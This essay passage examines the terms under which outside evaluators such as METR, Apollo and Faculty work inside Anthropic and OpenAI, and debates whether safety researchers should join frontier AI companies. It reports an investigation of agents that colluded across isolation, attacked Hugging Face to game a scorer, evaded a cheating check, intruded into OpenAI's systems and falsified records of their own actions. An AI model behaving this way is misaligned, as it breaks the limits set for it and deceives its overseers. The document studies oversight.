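The fear of losing access can affect even an honest evaluator. Suppose an evaluator expects to do four more investigations at a company, each about as useful to the public as the present one. Blunt wording would make the present report 20% more useful but raise the chance that the company ends the relationship by ten percentage points. The public would gain the equivalent of 0.2 investigations and lose an expected 0.4 (10% of four), so mild wording looks better even to an evaluator who cares only about the public. If a contract guaranteed the four investigations, the evaluator could be blunt without putting them at risk. These numbers are invented, but people in the field know the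 pressure. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### METR's earlier reviews

METR has tested models in partnership with AI companies since 2023. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to say that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under confidentiality agreements. Some of these limits lasted, and METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

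METR was finding ways to tell readers whether a company had removed anything important. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions. A reviewer who has read both can tell whether the redacted passages would weaken the argument.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied a similar procedure to four companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chain of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. The companies had no editorial control over that version. METR states at the start of it that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

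Even if a company doesn't control the text of a report, it can weaken the report's criticisms by limiting what evidence is published. If METR bases a criticism on four incidents and the company lets it mention only one, METR can still publish the criticism, but readers will see a much weaker case for it. The statement about redactions at least tells readers that something is missing, if they trust METR.

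### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented visit by outsiders followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI's agents did and how the three investigated it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which hired Greenblatt for the investigation. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

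On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how good OpenAI's safeguards and response were, and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The work at OpenAI was planned to last two days, although METR had acknowledged, according to The Decoder, that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

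Those two days became six, over three visits, because the researchers kept finding gaps in their data. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon received about 200 more. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of those to an agent in the set. With so few messages, the true share that could be matched might plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 48%, but the set was probably missing most of the relevant activity.

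OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts with a simple search and invited the team back. The agents in the final set of about 1,300 transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is the strongest evidence that the visit was more than a formality, because if the researchers had accepted the first set, they would have described the attack from a minority of the records without knowing it. OpenAI also deserves credit, since it could have let them publish with a warning about the gaps.

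The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they spent much of their effort evading a check for cheating that OpenAI had never installed. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though the researchers found only small tests of this.

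### Relying on AI to read the records

Three people could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many contained millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was three million tokens, the whole set came to nearly 3 billion words. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about a century to finish it.

The team therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, when one attacking agent submitted malicious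 code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, they did not clearly describe this as deceptive. Wijk and colleagues never caught the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The message count is fairly easy to check, so it deserves more trust than the account of the agents' goals, which depends more on these summaries. The researchers could not question the main model, which ran about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the team's questions during a month when they were already busy with the incident.

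OpenAI let the team describe the general scope and terms of the visit, but could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained over 100 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the team paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stand by their conclusions, but admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. The pressure towards mild wording affected even a team that had refused the company's money and was unusually frank about its own position.

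### The argument over what evaluators may publish

On 12 September, soon after the investigation, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish key findings without editorial control. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Two people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

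Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of a report, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

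Companies have good reason to keep secrets from outside evaluators, who can't forget a valuable training method before visiting a competitor. But readers sometimes need to know a secret in order to judge the risk. For example, Greenblatt asked companies not to build designs that leave less of a model's reasoning in writing. If a company used such a design, safety researchers would want to know immediately, but disclosing it could help competitors. The company could honestly give a commercial reason for redacting it, even if the evaluator honestly considered the redaction a cover-up.

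Monitoring the evaluators would protect company secrets but deter employees from telling the evaluators anything awkward. The rule against working at two companies would be easier to defend if dozens of organisations were qualified, but Anthropic and OpenAI both used METR.

More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had set out minimum conditions for independence in a public letter on 18 September. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) reports that, under these conditions, no frontier AI company could own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and an evaluator's payment could not depend on its findings. The signatories, who numbered more than 200 by October, also asked for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation.

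### Anthropic's evaluators

On the same day as the letter, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic's, which made the choice hard to reconcile with the letter's condition about other business. According to AFP, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it says governments or a shared fund should eventually pay. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

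ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* (2026) describes the plan for Faculty. Its specialists are to have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, speak directly to staff and check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. The companies were still working out the details when they announced the deal. By mid-October, Anthropic was describing its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

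Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic said six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

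Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
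- The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

Anthropic may promote an evaluator after seeing its work, and has said it will consider doing so for SecureBio. Extending trust gradually is a sensible way to handle secrets, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to make a good impression. A clearer rule would base promotion on how well an evaluator protects information, regardless of whether its first report was flattering.

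The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture (the overall design of the network). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. The exclusion of architecture could matter most of the three, because a new architecture could make a model's reasoning harder to read. METR would have to know enough about the change to ask for the details.

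Anthropic also doesn't let the rest of METR see what the six see, not even researchers who work with the company on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the six to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes the company promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use. Depending on the assessment, these include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

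Apollo's work is the most ambitious of the four. Mowshowitz writes that a team of six from Apollo, a research group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months on four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the last claim is true, OpenAI has a decent chance of noticing that one of the others is false.

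METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment across the company, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have agreed only provisionally to a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

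Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. A longer follow-up, planned for early 2027, would look at how the results influence release decisions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

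The rules about people are stricter than the rules about records. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which summarises reporting by NPR, says evaluators may have substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list. They can ask to speak to others but must involve OpenAI's management first. They have no access to Slack, where staff exchange messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

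The table compares the six arrangements. The Anthropic columns are based on Reuters, AFP, ITPro and Clubic, and the OpenAI columns are based mostly on Mowshowitz and Pravda.ru. All of these sources draw largely on announcements by the companies and evaluators.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
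| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Duration | No end date reported | Five-year investment plan | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks, then about eight more in 2027 | Not reported |
| Models and records | Similar to internal risk teams, with three exclusions | Employee-like access planned, limited at first | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Selected models, alignment tests and results | "Deep access", few details |
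| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Direct contact planned | Approved staff, others on request | Approved staff, others on request | Approved staff, others on request | Approved staff, others on request |
| Internal messages | Not reported | Not reported | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Funding | METR's own | Anthropic | Not reported | METR's own | Not reported | Not reported |
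| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Anthropic approves reports from new evaluators | Two public reports | Not reported | Nothing about internal-only models | Some findings, after OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, open to public challenge | Not reported | Confidential information, with the effect explained | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

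### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak says the programme treats evaluators like contractors hired for particular tasks. Their objections follow from the published terms, though both men lost their jobs in the October dismissals and have reason to be angry.

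Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. A list of approved interviewees makes this harder, because the company can only list people whose relevance it already understands. If an evaluator hears that a contractor on another team once switched off a monitor, the next step should be a quick chat with that contractor. Under OpenAI's rules, the evaluator has to ask management first, and by the time the two of them talk, everyone knows what the conversation is about.

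Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI attests to it, meaning formally confirms it, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a test in August. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't report what she said. The rule is partly reasonable, since staff can be wrong and a casual remark is poor evidence. But the easiest way for Apollo to verify her story would be to read her team's messages from August, and it can't open Slack. The two restrictions together are therefore much more limiting than either would be alone.

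Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He is still glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom he quotes, thinks the collaborations are a reasonable first step.

OpenAI replies that no established industry standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It is right about the standards, but several proposals were already available. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework that sets out four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI. AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, developed the framework with 47 co-authors. METR had published its own proposals in October,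 asking for private staff interviews and for the same codebase access as an employee doing similar work. Anthropic had announced its terms with METR a month before OpenAI signed. Altman's promise had also set a rough standard, since everyone at OpenAI knows roughly what an employee can access.

The critics are right about staff contact and messages. Their case is weaker on technical records, because OpenAI is offering source code and checkpoints for some assessments. A specialist with those may learn more about one training run than a generalist with an employee's access. OpenAI's arrangement resembles four commissioned studies, which can answer a question well if somebody has thought to ask it.

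### How much six people can cover

Even METR's team at Anthropic can look at only a small part of the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Trask's count of Anthropic's employees works out to roughly 930 per METR evaluator.

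By rechecking a random sample of cases, outside evaluators can find out whether carelessness is common, but they will probably miss a rare disaster unless somebody inside tells them where to look. Suppose that each week the six-person METR team rechecks a random five of the 50 or so high-priority cases that Anthropic's human reviewers receive. If the reviewers mishandle one case every week, the team has a 65% chance of catching at least one mistake within ten weeks (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they mishandle only one case in that time, the chance is 10%.

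UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risks. This matters because an insider whose manager has ignored a warning can mention it to an evaluator, who can check the records and, if they support the warning, publish a finding that the insider never could. At OpenAI that conversation would have to go through the approved list, and the October dismissals have given staff another reason to avoid it.

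### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, only access to models and free use of them. It can afford this because it receives large donations, including commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few other organisations could work unpaid on this scale, so a rule against evaluators taking a company's money would leave most of the work to METR and governments.

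The researchers' letter did not go that far. It objects to payment that depends on the findings, which leaves room for a fixed fee. But even a fixed fee can depend indirectly on the findings if the company decides each year whether to renew it. A consulting firm that also sells the company's products to its own clients has even more to lose. Anthropic says it requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company, according to Clubic. Faculty does not clearly meet that requirement, and the simplest remedy would be the shared fund that Anthropic says it wants.

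Evaluators that refuse AI companies' money can still face doubts about their independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. People in AI safety often share friends, former employers and donors, which is hard to avoid in a small field that requires rare expertise. These ties don't show that any finding is wrong, but they make it more useful to have several evaluators with different backgrounds.

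### Coming to share the company's outlook

Evaluators can lose their independence without anyone paying or threatening them. They sit among friendly, overworked engineers who explain, often with good reasons, why each test had to be shorter than planned. After a year, the evaluators may have stopped asking why tests are cut short, and may describe practices as normal that would have alarmed them in their first week. They may also hope to work at the company, or dislike embarrassing people they see every day.

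When an evaluator drops an objection after a year inside a company, it is hard to tell whether they have become too sympathetic to the company or have learned that the objection was wrong. One way to find out is to show the same evidence to someone who has never worked there. The information barrier between METR's embedded team and the rest of METR makes this difficult, so it would be worth giving one or two colleagues outside the team access to that evidence.

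Regulators in older industries deal with the problem partly by rotating staff. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and has traditionally limited each inspector to seven years at one plant, to keep them objective.

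A seven-year limit would do nothing at a frontier AI company, where the models and many of the staff change every year or two. OpenAI's short assessments, on the other hand, leave evaluators little time to use what they learn about the company. If a newcomer needs three months to learn how a company works, a four-month visit leaves one month of well-informed work, while a seven-year posting leaves 81 months out of 84. A stay of intermediate length seems better. For example, METR could replace two of its six people at Anthropic every six months. Each would then stay 18 months, and at any time four of the six would have at least six months' experience.

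Rotation would work less well for AI evaluators than for nuclear inspectors, because so few people can do the job and each evaluator leaves knowing company secrets. Nuclear plants are also legally required to admit a new inspector when one leaves, whereas an AI company could let the arrangement lapse.

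## The case against joining

Shlegeris assumes that a concerned person who joins an AI company does at least a little good there. Remmelt Ellen rejected this on 7 February 2024 in the post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024). He argues that a technical safety researcher at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic should expect to do more harm than good, for four reasons:

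- Safety researchers can't catch up with engineers who keep making models larger and connecting them to more things.
- Safety research also helps companies build more capable and more marketable products.
- Competition changes the job. Managers can order a safety researcher to do work she never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues are bad for her judgement.
- Companies use visible safety work to attract idealistic recruits, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which critics call safety-washing.

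Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the first and third reasons could make the job less useful but could hardly make it harmful, since a researcher who achieves nothing has only wasted her time. He thought the fourth reason, and to some extent the second, could in principle do real damage, but he doubted that they did enough to make the job harmful overall.

He may have dismissed the third too quickly, since a talented researcher whose manager moves her to product work does improve the product. Ellen had heard indirectly that Google managers were making DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their time preparing Gemini for launch, though he couldn't confirm it. Ellen could see some work of this kind as a diversion, while Shah could see it as success because he wants his team to get its techniques into Gemini.

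Joe Rogero reached a similar conclusion in an essay of 11 June 2025, writing that he always says no when software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier AI company. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. It first published *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) and then substantially revised it in August 2024. Koehler (2024) explained that events since the first version had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. The article now says "it's complicated" and tells readers to judge both the role and the company.

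### Whether safety work speeds development

The critics' favourite example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Many researchers consider this an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Rogero thinks other safety work carries similar risks. For instance, engineers can train a model to score higher on a test of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher who works out how a network functions may also learn how to make it more efficient.

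Safety work can also remove a reason to hold a product back. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files in one job out of 50, so hardly anybody buys it. A safety researcher cuts the rate to one in 50,000, and thousands of businesses install the agent. If the agent also has a hidden tendency to seek power, the researcher has helped spread that tendency too.

80,000 Hours accepts that human feedback arguably sped up the field, but still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance. It acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research has done so. The evidence on both sides is poor. Nobody knows how AI would have developed without human feedback, and critics picked the example because it was a commercial success.

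The objection is weaker for the safeguards Shlegeris has in mind. A monitor that looks for sabotage doesn't make a model more capable, and it uses compute that the company could have spent on something else. A careful company might deploy a risky agent only because it has a good monitor, but a careless one would probably have deployed the agent anyway.

Commenters on Rogero's essay tried to put numbers on the trade-off. One supposed that the companies had a 20% chance of building safe superintelligence, and argued that raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another asked what would be given up for that gain if independent researchers, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the problem themselves.

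If the two efforts are independent and the success of either is enough, both fail 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). The insider lowers that figure by 0.002 points by adding 0.01 points to the company's chance of success. But if her work also speeds up AI enough to cut the outsiders' chance by 0.0025 points, it cancels that gain.

The 80% figure is very optimistic, and the calculation assumes that an outside solution is enough by itself. Rogero argued that even a company with no alignment researchers could probably apply a flawless published method. But Shah had difficulty getting finished techniques into Gemini, which suggests that this would be hard, and researchers are unlikely to publish anything flawless.

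The role matters at least as much as the employer. 80,000 Hours thinks training larger models with more data and compute speeds up AI progress most, while later training and applications speed it up less directly. It says the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including sales and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI.

80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous expert who argues that one person hardly affects the pace of AI development. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000. The 2025 field analysis counts roughly 600 technical safety researchers, so one more adds 1/600. But most conference authors have never worked on a frontier model, so an engineer at a leading company probably speeds up AI development by much more than 1/6,000. 80,000 Hours is wary of this kind of argument because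 people can use it to justify unethical work.

### Lending the company credibility

Ellen's main claim, in a summary by Cotton-Barratt that Ellen agreed with, is that safety researchers do much more to make a company look safer than to make it safer. A company depends on recruits, customers, investors and regulators, who might restrict it if it looked dangerous.

There is some evidence about whether a commitment to safety attracts recruits. Leike left OpenAI in 2024 to do much the same job at Anthropic. Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that a demonstrated commitment to safety might matter more and more in hiring, in a market where pay packages had reportedly reached $10 million. At OpenAI, Quiñonero Candela, the former head of Preparedness, had become head of recruiting by July 2025, according to the speaker notes for OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025). That doesn't show that his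 background attracted anyone, but he could presumably reassure a candidate worried about catastrophic risk.

However, if a safety reputation attracts staff, companies also have a reason to earn one, and staff can threaten to leave for a safer rival. Ellen draws comparisons with the tobacco, drug and oil industries but doesn't measure how AI safety teams affect customers and legislators.

Cotton-Barratt's best reply was that investors and regulators can't tell whether a safety team is excellent or mediocre. If one good researcher stays away, the company looks just as safe to them but is slightly less safe. Ellen called this a fair argument and said he would think about it. The argument works for an unknown researcher but less well for a famous one, whose name outsiders would recognize.

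Carlsmith, who had written publicly about AI risk for years, tried to limit this effect when he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he did not endorse all of the company's past behaviour and that he seemed to be substantially more worried about misalignment than its typical employee or leader. He also admitted that choosing Anthropic over its competitors was a real sign of approval. Most people who heard that he had joined probably never read his reservations.

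A well-known insider can also take the approval back. When Leike and Coxon resigned, their criticism attracted attention partly because they had worked there.

Organisations that recommend these jobs may also lend the companies credibility. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours in 2023 that its job board listed IT support and prompt-writing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. 80,000 Hours removed one engineering job soon afterwards and the prompt-writing job in February 2024, after Ellen's post. It also restored links to its advice on working at AI companies, which it had accidentally deleted from the listings.

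In the LessWrong discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argued that whether to join an AI company should not be only an individual decision. One refusal changes little, but if a whole community stopped recommending these companies, the public would learn that people worried about AI did not approve of them. Ellen would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking people" join. Nobody has tried such a boycott, so its effect on public opinion is a guess. A more predictable effect is that the companies' staff would be less concerned about AI risk.

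The credibility problem is probably worst at the company where Shlegeris most wants people to go. A careless company can announce that it has a safety team once it hires one respected researcher, but a 200th hire doesn't change people's opinion of a careful company. After the Grok scandal, xAI had an obvious public relations reason to advertise safety jobs, though it may also have had other reasons.

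### Pay, shares and colleagues

Suppose a company gives a researcher shares worth $2 million, which become hers in equal monthly parts over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she gives up $1.25 million. If the share price has tripled by then, she gives up $3.75 million. Leaving would therefore be hardest for her when the company is growing quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of such "golden handcuffs".

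Colleagues may influence a safety researcher even more than money does. A researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team collected arguments for and against such jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, and expected people's views to drift towards the typical view around them, perhaps too slowly for them to notice. The researcher thought financial pressure was most worrying for people who decide on releases, and more worrying at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff could rarely sell their shares, than at Google or Meta.

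80,000 Hours thinks working at a leading AI company is unlikely to completely reverse someone's views, since these companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It adds that colleagues may change a person's mind with good arguments. Rogero is much more pessimistic and thinks the pressure to build more capable AI can distort everything employees think, do and say.

Carlsmith took precautions before he started. He agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only for public writing about his own work there, and that he could otherwise write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. But he refused to promise that he would never come to agree with his new colleagues, because they might be right.

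No good study has tracked people's views before and after they join a frontier AI company. People who resign in protest are much easier to notice than people who gradually stop objecting. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms shows that money doesn't silence everyone, but few people have faced that choice in public.

As a simple precaution, a researcher can write down before joining what would make her leave, and give the list to a friend outside the company. Suppose she joined Anthropic in 2025 and wrote that she would resign if it dropped its pledge to pause. When Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, she would have had to resign or tell her friend why she had changed her mind. She might have had a good reason, as Karnofsky thought he did.

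Career advisers have interests and social ties too. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, co-founded its largest funder. Rogero's essay appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the employers he recommends.

### What the same person could do elsewhere

A safety job inside a company can reduce risk and still be the wrong choice for someone who could do more elsewhere. Rogero considers policy and technical governance the most urgent and neglected work. He wants capable people to prepare concrete proposals now, so that governments have something to adopt when a crisis makes them willing to act. For people who want to keep using their machine learning skills, he suggests groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

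Safety researchers can also do useful work outside AI companies. Redwood pioneered AI control before companies adopted it, and independent evaluators can say publicly that a release was dangerous. 80,000 Hours notes that government institutes struggle to recruit because they can't match company pay, so a good candidate may be harder to replace at an institute than at a company.

Safety researchers can also work at the hospitals, banks and software firms that use AI. Someone who knows how models fail could decide what an agent may do with patients' records. This would prevent real harm but probably do little to stop a frontier model from escaping its developer.

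Carlsmith agrees with the critics that restraining AI development is extremely important. But he doesn't want everyone to work on that, because most plans for slowing down are meant to give technical safety research more time, and somebody has to do that research. He also thinks companies are well placed to help with restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

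A person can also work inside a company first and outside it later. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two examples from OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led the company's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the influential scenario *AI 2027*.

These are two conspicuous successes, and nobody has counted the employees who left and achieved little, or who never left. Rogero also argues that anyone good enough to get a research job at a frontier company can already do good research elsewhere, and that these companies offer little mentoring. Starting a career inside one can also make it harder to move to a government or an independent evaluator, which may distrust someone who still owns company shares.

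### What the disagreement turns on

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about who would take the job otherwise. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that if a concerned person declines, the company will hire someone less skilled and less worried and do nearly as much safety-washing. The participant thought this probably justified taking even jobs that advance capabilities, partly because colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried safety researcher.

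80,000 Hours doesn't think a person can justify taking a harmful job by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. A company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up would have. High pay and fast hiring also suggest that companies are short of talent, in which case an extra applicant increases the total amount of work done.

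If someone else would have taken the job, a researcher can also claim less of the good she does there. If her replacement would have done 90% as much to speed up AI, she is responsible for only the last 10% of the harm, but by the same reasoning she can take credit only for the part of a safeguard that her replacement wouldn't have built.

The evidence on who would fill a safety job if a researcher turned it down is mostly anecdotal. The researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum thought many more people wanted safety jobs at frontier companies than the companies could hire, but didn't know how much worse the next candidate would be. 80,000 Hours says some of these jobs are very hard to fill. Both can be true if most applicants lack the necessary experience. Companies know who came second for each job, but don't publish that information.

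People also disagree about how much one employee can change. Rogero says no one entering the field now could meaningfully slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a company. That is probably true of one new recruit, but Shlegeris's ten people can reduce risk without slowing anything down. Groups have had mixed results, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the fate of the Superalignment team show.

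Derek Shiller, replying to Ellen, thought even people with no power might be worth having inside a company. They could learn things that would be useful later, leave a written record of warnings, or be ready if the company's politics changed. He also guessed that capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried about it. This is plausible, but the worried person can also come to take the danger less seriously.

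Ellen's view of safety researchers at AI companies depended on whether insiders would blow the whistle. He wrote in February 2024 that if some employees exposed bad engineering practices, he would have some hope that these researchers did more good than harm. The "Right to Warn" letter and the whistleblower complaints about OpenAI followed within months.

This partly meets Ellen's test, but he mainly wanted evidence of present harms, such as copying copyrighted work or exploiting data workers. He thought such evidence could support lawsuits and stop the companies long before they built anything catastrophic. The 2024 letter and complaints were mostly about other matters and did not stop any company.

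### Three candidates

Based on what each adviser has written, the table shows how they would probably answer two people. The first is an engineer with an offer to help train larger models. The second is a specialist in catastrophic risk with two offers to assess models before release, one from a company with almost no safety staff and one from a company with hundreds.

| Adviser | Engineer, general research | Specialist, almost no safety staff | Specialist, hundreds of safety staff |
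|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | No | No, unless she can narrow what the models are used for or is ready to blow the whistle | No, with the same exceptions |
| Rogero | No | No, work on policy or at an independent group | No, for the same reason |
| 80,000 Hours | No, unless he has great trust in the company's leaders | Perhaps, since the role is good but the company is doubtful | Probably, if the job suits her |
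| Shlegeris | Little reason to go | Usually yes, if she has the right skills | Much less valuable, unless other companies can use her research |

The engineer's case is the easiest to decide because his job is to make models more powerful, even if he might also influence his colleagues. He should decline unless he has unusually strong reasons to think the world is safer if this particular company gets ahead. The company's own description of its mission is a poor reason. 80,000 Hours recommends looking instead at costly actions, such as what the company spends on safety.

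The specialist's choice depends most on whom each company would hire if she declined. Suppose the company with almost no safety staff is equally likely to leave the job empty or hire someone half as useful. On average, a quarter of her work would get done without her, so she adds the other 75%. Suppose also that the company with hundreds of safety staff would certainly hire someone 90% as useful, so she adds only 10% there. Her work would have to be 7.5 times as useful at the larger employer for her to add as much by joining it.

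It could be, if the careless company ignores everything she writes. She would then do little except make the company look responsible, which is what Ellen fears. Before accepting, she should ask who will read her assessments and whether anyone has to respond to them before a release. She should also get her duties in writing, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles. If the answers are good and she can afford to quit, Shlegeris's advice seems right for her. If nobody with authority will read her work, she should turn the job down.

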